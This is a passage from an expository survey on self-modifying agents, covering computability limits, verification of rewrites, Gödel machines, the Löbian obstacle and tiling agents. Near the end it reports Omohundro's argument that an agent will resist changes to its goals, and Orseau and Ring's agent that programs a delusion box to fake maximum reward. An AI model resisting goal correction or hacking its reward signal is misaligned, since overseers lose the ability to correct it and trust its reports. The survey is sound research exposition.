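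Lu's theorem concerns an agent whose every revision is effective relative to A, which means that a program with access to A could work out the next state from the present one. If the whole process finishes on every input with the right answer, then the task was computable from A to begin with. The proof constructs a single program that

1. sets up the agent's initial state for the given input,
2. works out one state after another, consulting A whenever the agent would, and
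3. returns the agent's answer when the agent stops.

This program never changes, although the agent it simulates may replace its solver, evaluator and improver. The proof allows any number of revisions, as long as they eventually stop on each input.

The theorem covers the choice of solver as well as the solver, which matters because the choice itself could be uncomputable. Even when no algorithm can settle a yes-or-no question for all numbers, one of two trivial programs, "always say yes" or "always say no", gives the right answer for any single number. An agent that switched to the right program each time would answer everything correctly using only trivial programs, but no algorithm could do the switching.

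Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. By Lu's theorem, an agent without outside help cannot rewrite itself into a program that solves it, however many levels of improvers the agent builds. If the agent consults an additional source, E, the limit becomes what is computable from A and E together. An agent could therefore answer harder questions without changing its code, by forwarding them to a better source. For this reason, Lu treats changes of code and changes of access separately.

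In one sense, an agent that can revise its answers forever can do more than one that must give a final answer. Suppose a program is asked whether another program halts. It answers "no", runs the other program, and changes its answer to "yes" if that program halts. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right in every case, but a user who sees "no" can never be sure that it is final. If a computable rule could always stop the process at a correct answer, the task would be computable without endless revision. Logicians have known about this kind of trial-and-error computation since the 1960s.

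Lu also proved that any finite record of answers is consistent with both a computable source and one as hard as the halting problem. Recorded answers from an experiment therefore cannot alone establish that an agent, or a mixture of molecules, is uncomputable in Kampis's sense.

The theorem sets no limit on speed. In one of Lu's examples, an agent stores its answers for more and more numbers in a table and looks them up when the same questions come up again. It can keep getting faster on more questions indefinitely without ever solving a task that was uncomputable before. The theorem also does not determine which solver an agent will find, how much experience it will need, or whether it will find a correct program at all, even if one exists.

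### Three queries that leave a rule open

To study when an agent can establish that it has found the right solver, Lu analysed a learner that asks a teacher for answers and aims to stop asking. In the smallest example, a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number from its last three binary digits: the fours, twos and units. The rule selects a subset of these digits, counts the 1s among them and gives 1 if the count is odd. The learner starts with all this information except which digits the rule selects, which leaves eight possible rules. The true rule selects the twos and units.

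| Query | Last three digits | Reply if the rule uses twos and units | Reply if the rule uses only the fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6. The reply to 3 reduces the eight rules to four, and the reply to 5 reduces them to two, the true rule and the one that uses only the fours digit. The reply to 6 eliminates neither, because it can be worked out from the first two replies. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 column by column, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, gives the digits of 6, so under every rule of this form the reply to 6 is the sum of the other two replies, 0 + 1 = 1. The learner could still choose the wrong one of the two remaining rules and be wrong about half of all numbers.

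If it asks about 1 instead of 6, the reply eliminates the second rule. The learner can then answer for every whole number without the teacher, including 1,001, which ends in the same three digits as 1. No learner could be sure of identifying the rule in fewer than three queries, because two yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most four possibilities.

The learner can modify itself by rewriting the program that proposes queries. A guard checks each proposal before it reaches the teacher. If earlier replies already determine the answer, or if the proposer takes too long, the guard substitutes a query about 1, 2 or 4, choosing one whose answer is still unknown. The learner therefore finishes in three queries even if it rewrites the proposer badly. The guard and the stored replies belong to the fixed core, and the guarantee no longer holds if the learner can edit them.

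Lu also ran simulations with rules over 12 digits. Every method finished after 12 queries, so Lu compared how many answers each learner could be sure of before then. Partway through, the inputs that came up most often changed. From then until it finished, a learner that kept rewriting its list of queries was sure of about 50% of inputs on average, against 9% for a learner with a frozen list. But a fixed procedure that always chose the query that settled the most inputs in the current sample reached 53%, and took about half a millisecond per run, compared with nearly five for the learner that rewrote its list.

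Other simulations tested when to dismiss the teacher. One rule dismissed it once the learner's predictions had stayed the same through two consecutive checks. In one setting, where some combinations of the digits were rare, this rule left the learner wrong on more than 2% of inputs in 193 of 600 trials. Stable predictions are therefore not reliable evidence that the queries have covered every case.

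### No general checker for rewritten programs

The learner could be certain only because it knew that the last three digits determined everything. If an agent has rewritten its own features, someone has to work out from the code what the features can do, and Lu proved that no general procedure can do this. For any program P, suppose the agent has a single feature of the number n, which is 1 if P stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. Running P for n steps is enough to compute it. If P never stops, the feature is always 0, only one rule is possible and the learner needs no queries. If P stops after ten million steps, the feature is 1 from then on, and the learner needs a query to choose between two rules. A procedure that could always tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem.

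The same construction shows that no procedure can supply, for every pair of programs, a finite set of tests adequate to confirm that a rewrite behaves like the original. Let the original program always return 0, and let the rewrite return 1 for the number n if P stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. If P never stops, the two programs agree on every number, and any set of tests is adequate. If P does stop, an adequate set must include a number large enough to expose the difference. Running the tests would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no procedure can determine for every P. If the agent has a guarantee that the two programs differ, it can find a disagreement by trying one number after another.

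The general result is Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. No algorithm can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text is written, and if some programs have it and others lack it.

Suppose the hospital robot's engineers want an acceptance rule that approves a new map-update rule exactly when the new rule never returns a negative time. Someone could submit a map-update rule that runs an arbitrary program P and returns −1 if P halts. If P never halts, the map-update rule returns nothing, so the acceptance rule must approve it. To give the correct verdict, the acceptance rule would again have to determine whether P halts. Rice's proof uses the same method for every property of this kind.

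The theorem rules out an acceptance rule that gives the right verdict on every rewrite anyone could submit. It still allows a rule that rejects every harmful rewrite along with some harmless ones, such as all those it cannot settle within an hour. A person or a program may also still be able to prove that a particular rewrite is safe. The theorem does not apply if the agent may make only certain kinds of change. For example, if times are in whole seconds, the hospital robot's update rule has only 90,000 possible pairs of inputs. If the robot also cuts off any calculation after one second and keeps the old time, a checker can try every pair in at most 25 hours.

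### Learning steps that preserve a verified property

Restricting the changes can make the check much quicker, or unnecessary. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) is about agents that keep learning after deployment but must still obey certain rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human is too general to check, so Gordon replaced it with precise properties, such as never deleting a user's file.

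Her agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata. A plan of this kind consists of a fixed set of states, the actions allowed in each state, and conditions for moving from one state to another. In her running example, a far rover collects samples on another planet and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander receives samples, transmits data to Earth or pauses. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so the combined plan has at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. She wanted the combined plan to satisfy two properties:

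- The intermediary rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. This is an invariance property, which forbids some combination of actions.
- Whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. This is a response property, which requires one action to be followed at some point by another.

Model checking can verify both by searching all the joint states that the agents can reach. The search always ends because the number of these states is finite, whereas Rice's theorem concerns programs with no such bound. But the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 joint states. Rechecking them after each learning step could take too long for agents in the field.

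Gordon therefore asked which learning steps can never break a property that held before. Suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged and the lander deletes the transmit action from its plan. A plan satisfies a property only if every sequence of actions it allows does so. Deleting an action removes some sequences and adds none, so both properties still hold and nobody needs to check them again. Other learning steps might break a property. For example, if the lander learned to transmit while in its receiving state, it could do so just as the intermediary rover was delivering, which the first property forbids.

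For steps that can break a property, Gordon designed algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. In her timing tests, one of these was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification, though most rechecks would save less time. A failed recheck produces a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates the property, which helps the agent choose another learning step or repair the plan. Gordon left the repair itself to future work.

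A change can also preserve a property without improving the plan. For example, a lander that has deleted its transmit action can never transmit during a delivery, but it also sends no data to Earth. The properties limit the damage learning can do, but the agent needs another measure to tell whether it is learning anything useful.

### Proofs about machine code that changes itself

Gordon's agents change their plans but not the program that interprets them. Programmers have also proved properties of machine code that overwrites itself, one program at a time. The usual tool is Hoare logic, which is used to prove that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. Traditional versions assume that the code in memory stays fixed. In 2007 Cai and colleagues dropped this assumption and treated code like any other data in memory. They also published a set of self-modifying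 programs, which later researchers used as test cases. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques* presents one of these later projects, an automatic analyser that extracts memory-safety properties from self-modifying programs. Its developers proved the analyser correct with the Coq proof assistant.

 They ran it on several of the 2007 programs, as they report in *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code*.

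A more practical case is the just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into the processor's machine code while the program is running and then executes the result, so data the compiler has just written becomes code. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen (2010) proved two such compilers correct for x86 processors, the type in most personal computers. One translates the whole program first. The other translates each part when the program needs it, so the generated code can call the compiler, which may alter the code that called it.

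The processor keeps copies of instructions in a cache, and it may go on executing an old copy after the program has overwritten the original in memory. So Myreen modelled the memory and the cache separately, and his logic treats data as code only when the two agree. His compilers accept a small language with eight instructions, enough to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. He proved that whenever a program in this language runs to completion, the generated machine code ends with the same results, and he used a program to check each step of the proof.

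The theorem covers every program in the small language, but only these two compilers, and a person had to work out what must stay true while the code changed. More general tools are still at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a system for machine-checked proofs about code that modifies even parts of its own instructions. Buzzetti verified a toy program in detail and sketched how to verify a hot patcher, a program that repairs software while it runs.

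In these projects, the proofs come from people or from checking software that the changes do not alter. An agent that must justify its own rewrites with proof machinery it may also rewrite faces further limits that follow from the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

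## Can an agent prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after the agent itself proves that the rewrite is useful. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

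### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine runs for T cycles. In cycle t, its complete state is s(t) and the environment's state is Env(t). As in Turing's machines, a fixed function F gives the next complete state. The complete state contains a clock, the latest input and output, and the program p. At the start, p has two main parts that run alongside each other: a policy, e, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher. The policy can be any existing learning algorithm, however poor. If engineers rebuilt the hospital robot as a Gödel machine, e would contain the route planner and the map-update rule, and the proof searcher would replace the nightly chooser.

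The utility function u is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present cycle until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(t) is the reward in cycle t, and E is the average over the ways the environment might behave, weighted by probability. The designers can choose a different function, such as the reward in the worst case.

The initial program also contains axioms, which are statements that the machine may use in a proof without deriving them:

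- Hardware axioms describe how each cycle changes the state. One of them might say that the counter marking the machine's place in its program goes up by 1 unless there is a jump.
- Reward axioms give the value of each kind of input and the cost of each instruction and action.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond. They can be as weak as the assumption that some computable process produces the inputs.
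- Uncertainty axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols.
- Initial state axioms give the machine's starting contents, including the text of p.
- Utility axioms define u.

Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own text, and p can include a routine of this kind so that it contains a full description of itself.

### How the machine finds and accepts a rewrite

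The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. They build up a proof using six instructions:

1. *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
2. *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the proof technique stops.
3. *delete-theorem* removes a line to free memory.
4. *set-switchprog* stores a candidate rewrite, which is a program called switchprog.
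5. *state2theorem* reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds there, with the time, as a new line. In Schmidhuber's example, an instruction that starts at cycle 7,770,000 produces a line about four bits of memory at cycle 7,775,555, because checking and reading take 5,555 cycles.
6. *check* tests whether the last line is a target theorem and, if so, carries out the rewrite.

Every line of a proof is therefore an axiom, an observation or a consequence of earlier lines. A target theorem compares two versions of a future moment t₁ that differ in a single stored bit, the switchbit:

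u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The machine runs switchprog if the bit is 1 and continues running p if it is 0. The theorem refers to a future moment, t₁, because matching a finished proof against the machine's current state takes time. If t₁ has not yet passed, *check* sets the bit to 1, waits for t₁ and transfers control to switchprog, which may overwrite p completely.

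The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their probabilities, which are higher for shorter programs. In phase i, a technique with probability P may run for 2ⁱ × P steps if that comes to at least one. Suppose a technique has probability 1/8 and needs 100 steps to prove a target theorem. It gets only 64 steps in phase 9 but succeeds in phase 10, when it gets 128. The ten phases take at most 2,046 steps in total, not counting cleanup after each technique.

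Longer techniques fare much worse. If the language has ten equally likely instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has probability 10⁻²⁰ and does not get any steps until phase 67. That phase has more than 10²⁰ steps in total, which could take over 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber answers that the searcher is part of p, so the machine can replace it with a faster one as soon as it proves that this is worthwhile. Marcus Hutter's earlier universal learners, by contrast, have fixed proof searchers and cannot remove such delays. But Schmidhuber's machine must still use the slow searcher to find the proof that justifies replacing it.

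### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A machine that accepts the first rewrite it can justify might seem likely to miss a larger gain. Suppose a machine has a million cycles left, completes one task every 100 cycles, and earns one unit of reward per task. It has found a rewrite that cuts the time per task to 50 cycles. If it searches for another 100,000 cycles, it will find a rewrite that cuts the time to 40. Each rewrite takes 2,000 cycles to install, and the search runs at the same speed with or without the first rewrite.

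| Choice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Install the 50-cycle program now and give up searching | 19,960 |
| Keep the present program until the 40-cycle one turns up | 1,000 + 22,450 = 23,450 |
| Install the 50-cycle program now, keep searching, then install the 40-cycle one | 1,960 + 22,450 = 24,410 |

A rewrite that doubles the machine's speed passes the test if it keeps the searcher but fails if it deletes it, because waiting is then worth more than making the change.

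Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This is because, if the switchbit stays at 0, p keeps searching and may install any rewrite it finds, so the utility of waiting already includes whatever the machine would gain from those rewrites. If one of them were worth waiting for, the right-hand side of the target theorem would be larger and the theorem would be false.

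The same reasoning applies to changes in how the machine changes itself. A rewrite that damaged the proof searcher would lower u, the expected reward for the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber therefore sees no need for a separate level of learning to learn, or for further levels above it.

"Optimal" here means optimal among the rewrites that this particular searcher would reach in the machine's lifetime, as measured by the machine's own u, whatever the designers put in it. The best possible program is not part of the comparison if its proof would take ten lifetimes to find.

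The axioms matter most of all. The theorem assumes only that they are consistent, which is too weak, because consistent axioms can still be false. If one of the robot's environment axioms is that the east corridor never closes, the robot may prove that it should delete its code for finding detours to save memory. The proof would be valid, but the robot would be stuck when the corridor closed. The axioms used in a proof have to be true for the rewrite to be an actual improvement.

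The fixed core of a Gödel machine consists only of F and the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input. The machine can rewrite everything else, including its axioms, the searcher and the acceptance rule in *check*. It can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the current one. This is the lock that Koch described. Schmidhuber also imagined a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building itself faster hardware from materials in its environment.

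Schmidhuber acknowledged that the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's work implies that some true statements have no proof in a given set of axioms, and no general method can decide every question about how programs behave. Some improvements can be proved, but the proofs are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber replied that people are no better off, because they cannot do much either if nobody can prove that a change is useful. This argument is less convincing for everyday engineering, where people adopt many changes because they did well in tests.

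He also noted that the machine only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either, and that small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. For this case he used a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the change makes things no worse.

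Schmidhuber left open which theorems to supply as extra axioms so that a practical machine would not have to prove everything from scratch. He and Bas Steunebrink later worked on an implementation, beginning with a reflective programming language similar to 3-Lisp. A Gödel machine needs such a language, but it must also find useful proofs about a realistic environment, which is harder. The full design has apparently still not been implemented.

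### An agent that relies on its own proofs

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. People can assume this from outside the machine, but the machine has to work with what it can prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) that this causes trouble for one of the simplest changes an agent could make, replacing itself with a version that reasons in the same way. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

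Suppose the hospital robot takes an action only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action will harm nobody. A new version of its software would find proofs faster but follow the same rule. To approve the new version, the robot must prove that all of the new version's actions will be harmless.

The robot can read the new version's code and prove that the new version acts only when T proves the action harmless. The robot must then get from "T proves that this action is harmless" to "this action is harmless". The engineers accept this step because they chose T and trust it, but the robot has to prove in T that the step is valid.

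Let S be the statement that a particular action is harmless, and write □S for "T proves S". The missing step is □S → S. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. So unless T proves S, it cannot prove that its proof of S would be reliable.

The proof uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then S is true." Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in any theory that includes basic arithmetic. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → S. Suppose T also proves □S → S.

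1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → S, which is equivalent to L.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because anyone can check a finished proof step by step, and T can express that check. Together with □L → S, this gives a proof of S.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves □L → □S.
4. T proves □S → S by assumption, so it also proves □L → S.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. It therefore proves □L as well.
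6. From □L and □L → S, T proves S.

This argument works for any S. The robot does not know which actions the new version will take, so it would need □S → S for every possible action, including pushing an oxygen cylinder down the stairs. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that pushing the cylinder is harmless too. If S is 0 = 1, then □S → S means that T is consistent, and the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

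An acceptance rule can approve many safe rewrites despite Rice's theorem, but the Löbian obstacle prevents approval in the ordinary case, where the successor reasons the same way as the agent and the agent has no particular reason to doubt it.

The robot could avoid the problem by working out every action the new version would take and proving each one harmless. But then it would have no use for the faster version. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the requirement to do without such predictions the Vingean Principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the agent may not fully understand itself or its own goals, so a successor could fail to serve those goals without being malicious.

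Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas real agents have limited memory and time. But in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources, so limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle.

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, written □S → S, where □ means "the agent knows". If the agent can also form sentences like L, Löb's argument shows that it knows everything, including falsehoods. For belief, the same problem arises from assuming only that an agent never believes a contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics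 that avoid the problem. Since the argument uses only self-reference and three rules about □, any replacement has to weaken one of these or restrict □S → S.

### What this means for Gödel machines

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines the problem in a simplified agent. A fallback policy specifies a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A capable but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

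An agent must justify installing a successor as it would any other action. It needs to know that the action really installs the successor, that the successor's default is at least as good as its own, and that the successor will do at least as well as that default. The first two are facts about the environment. The third again requires the step from "provable" to "true", because the successor departs from its default only when it has a proof. If both agents use ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the argument fails.

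Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent of this kind whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. It has trouble approving a successor that uses the same axioms, but it also has trouble evaluating the fallback. To prove a target theorem, the machine has to show that switching is strictly better than carrying on. If its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged searcher could prove anything, and might by luck "prove" that it should install the best possible program. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that it will be unable to prove any action strictly better than the fallback.

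That conclusion is slightly too strong, as one of Schmidhuber's examples shows. A machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial policy begins with a long preparation that earns nothing. Pressing at once earns the maximum in every remaining cycle, while any delay loses reward that no later rewrite can recover, however the machine comes to accept that rewrite. The machine can therefore prove that switching is better without relying on its own consistency. But in most environments it has no such limit on what it could gain by waiting.

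### The button that nobody presses

An agent can't safely assume that its successors' proofs are reliable. Logicians can construct a theory that makes this assumption about its own proofs, but by Löb's theorem the theory is inconsistent. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows what could go wrong in practice.

An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave everything, including its own code, as it is. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way, the button gets pressed, so the agent may wait. Every later version is in the same position and waits for the same reason, so the button is never pressed.

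An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot make this argument, because it cannot conclude that its successor's argument would be sound, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the Löbian obstacle protects the agent here. Any way around the obstacle must let the agent approve safe successors without letting it put off its task forever.

### Theories that trust other theories

The simplest proposal gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true. But the agent can justify only seven rewrites this way. Starting with T₁,₀₀₀ would allow more rewrites, but still only a finite number, and each one would leave the agent able to prove less than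 before.

In 2013 Benja Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory also proves that, for a certain kind of statement, whatever the next theory proves is true. An agent that uses one theory can therefore approve a successor that uses the next, and the sequence never runs out. The kind of statement covered says that some condition holds for every number, where a computer can check the condition for each number in turn. "Nobody comes to harm at any step" has this form if the environment is computable, because a single harmful step would disprove it. "Somebody presses the button eventually" does not, because no finite period of waiting can disprove it.

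Expected rewards can fit this form if later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. After three steps, the remaining weights add up to 1/4, so all future rewards together can change the total by no more than 1/4. The agent can then express the comparison between two plans as an endless series of checks, each covering a finite number of steps. Because delayed rewards count for less, the agent also has less incentive to procrastinate.

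Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, in which every version of the agent uses the same theory. The theory contains a number, κ, whose value the axioms don't specify. If κ is above 0, an agent may accept any theorem that its successor proves, as long as it replaces κ with κ − 1 throughout the theorem.

Suppose each version of the robot acts only after proving that nobody will come to harm in the next κ steps. The robot may conclude from its successor's proof that nobody will come to harm in the κ − 1 steps after the handover. If the robot can also prove that the handover takes one step and is harmless, it has the required proof for all κ steps. The successor can justify its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

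The theory's axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, so an outside observer can conclude that nobody will ever come to harm. The robot can prove safety only for κ steps, because it cannot generalize from the unspecified number κ to every number. The method also does not help with the button. From a successor's proof that someone will press it, the robot can conclude only that someone will press it if κ is above 0, and the theory does not prove that κ is above 0.

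*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions keep every agent in the sequence above a chosen level of deductive power. The abstract of the tiling work more cautiously describes the puzzles of rational coherence as only partly addressed. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed a related technique, model polymorphism, for the theorem prover HOL. Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy assessed their 2015 paper, along with two others, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

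*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also considers limiting what the successor may do. If the successor can only think, and the original agent keeps control of all actions, the agent has to judge the successor's particular conclusions but need not give it general permission to act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some of the code off limits. The robot might rewrite its proof searcher but never the verifier or the code that controls its wheels. This is probably the easiest proposal to put into practice, but it enlarges the fixed core, which the Gödel machine was meant to reduce to the hardware.

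### Probabilities in place of proofs

People are often fairly confident that their future decisions will be good, though they can rarely prove it. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, partly in the hope of avoiding the Löbian obstacle. A year later, Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form. Stuart Armstrong had meanwhile observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

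*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that self. A property of the agent tiles if the agent always trusts its later selves to keep that property.

Many agents fail this test even without making logical errors. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. If that agent could modify itself before the toss, it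 would make itself pay after heads.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for self-modification. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation, so it pays without changing itself. Dai described one version that chooses a complete policy, which specifies an action for every situation, and another that chooses a single action each time.

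Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what an agent does and not on how it reaches its decisions. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses a complete policy never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is that any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the two have the same utility. For example, a robot could pretend to resolder its circuits and then act as if it had. Demski and colleagues point out that this agent has settled all its decisions in one calculation and does not have to trust a later self with anything.

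An agent that makes each choice separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars. It therefore presses red whenever q is more than 2/3, although it would get more by pressing green twice. This agent would have a reason to modify itself if it could force its other choice to be green.

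The most developed of their theorems therefore assumes that no such coordination problems arise. It also assumes that

- each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation,
- the agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision procedure, but not what they will be, and
- its estimate of how good those choices will be is at least as high as if it already knew them.

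Under these assumptions and a version of the fairness condition, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It does not have to predict its own actions, so the result satisfies the Vingean Principle, at least formally. Demski and colleagues recognise that the last assumption is very strong, and compare it to assuming that a chess player knows how good their next move will be before knowing which move it is.

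Unlike Schmidhuber's work, the theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, so it does not help an agent whose learning rule needs improvement. An agent that meets these conditions would also be indifferent to a modification it considers exactly as good as staying the same. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax the limit on self-modification, but not remove it. A learning agent cannot find out how good a permanent change is, because it cannot observe all the consequences in a finite time.

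The proof also assumes that the agent can assign sensible probabilities to the results of its own calculations before doing them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because if a statement has probability 1, so must all its logical consequences. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, offers a more suitable approach. Its logical inductors assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute for longer. For example, a logical inductor might give a probability of 1/10 to the claim that some distant digit of π is 7, until it has calculated the digit.

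The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues relaxed this standard, because a bettor who has calculated more digits of π can always win money from someone who has not. They required only that no betting strategy simple enough to describe and compute can easily exploit the inductor. Inductors that meet this standard have many useful properties, including some that concern how they reason about their own beliefs.

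However, logical induction is a theory of belief, and combining it with updateless decision theory has proved difficult. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, as when it pays $10 because of what it believed before the coin landed. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute. An updateless agent that used them could keep acting on absurd beliefs long after it had corrected them.

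The size of a complete set of beliefs is also a problem. Demski and colleagues want the agent's policy to depend on this set, so the agent needs a probability for each set it might come to have. But at any moment, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of those statements, so it would not have a probability yet.

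Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also assigns coherent probabilities to these longer statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with further constraints, this inductor would support a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one. Even that theorem would take the agent's utility function as given.

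## What would a goal-directed agent choose to change in itself?

The hospital robot chooses a corridor by comparing the utility it expects from each. If it can also rewrite its own code, it can compare rewrites in the same way, as actions that change the robot itself. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind will tend to protect its goals. A robot that values deliveries can expect more of them if its future self values them too, so it has a reason to refuse a change of goal. Whether it refuses depends on how it values the future and whether it foresees how it will behave after the change.

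### Agents that can lose their own code

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) compares agents that have different goals and can modify their own code. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can use it to study how an agent would pursue a goal if it had unlimited computation. In the paper, the environment can read an agent's code but not change it.

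Orseau and Ring also introduced a thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit. *Simpleton Gambit* (2020), a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes an agent that is offered more reward than any other action would bring if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action. A utility maximiser would accept, and would do very badly if it was wrong about the offer. Suppose the robot expects 10 units of reward from carrying on, while accepting brings 50 if the offer is genuine and nothing if it isn't. Accepting has the higher expected reward if the chance that the offer is genuine is above 1/5, so at a chance of 1/4 the robot accepts, even though it will probably end up with nothing.

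Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. They also gave each agent a delusion box, a device that the agent can program to alter its observations before they reach it. They compared four agents:

- The reinforcement-learning agent values the rewards that arrive with its observations.
- The goal-seeking agent values reaching a particular goal, preferably soon, and judges from its observations whether it has done so.
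- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out as many possible environments as it can.

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward when the box is not real. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 0.5.

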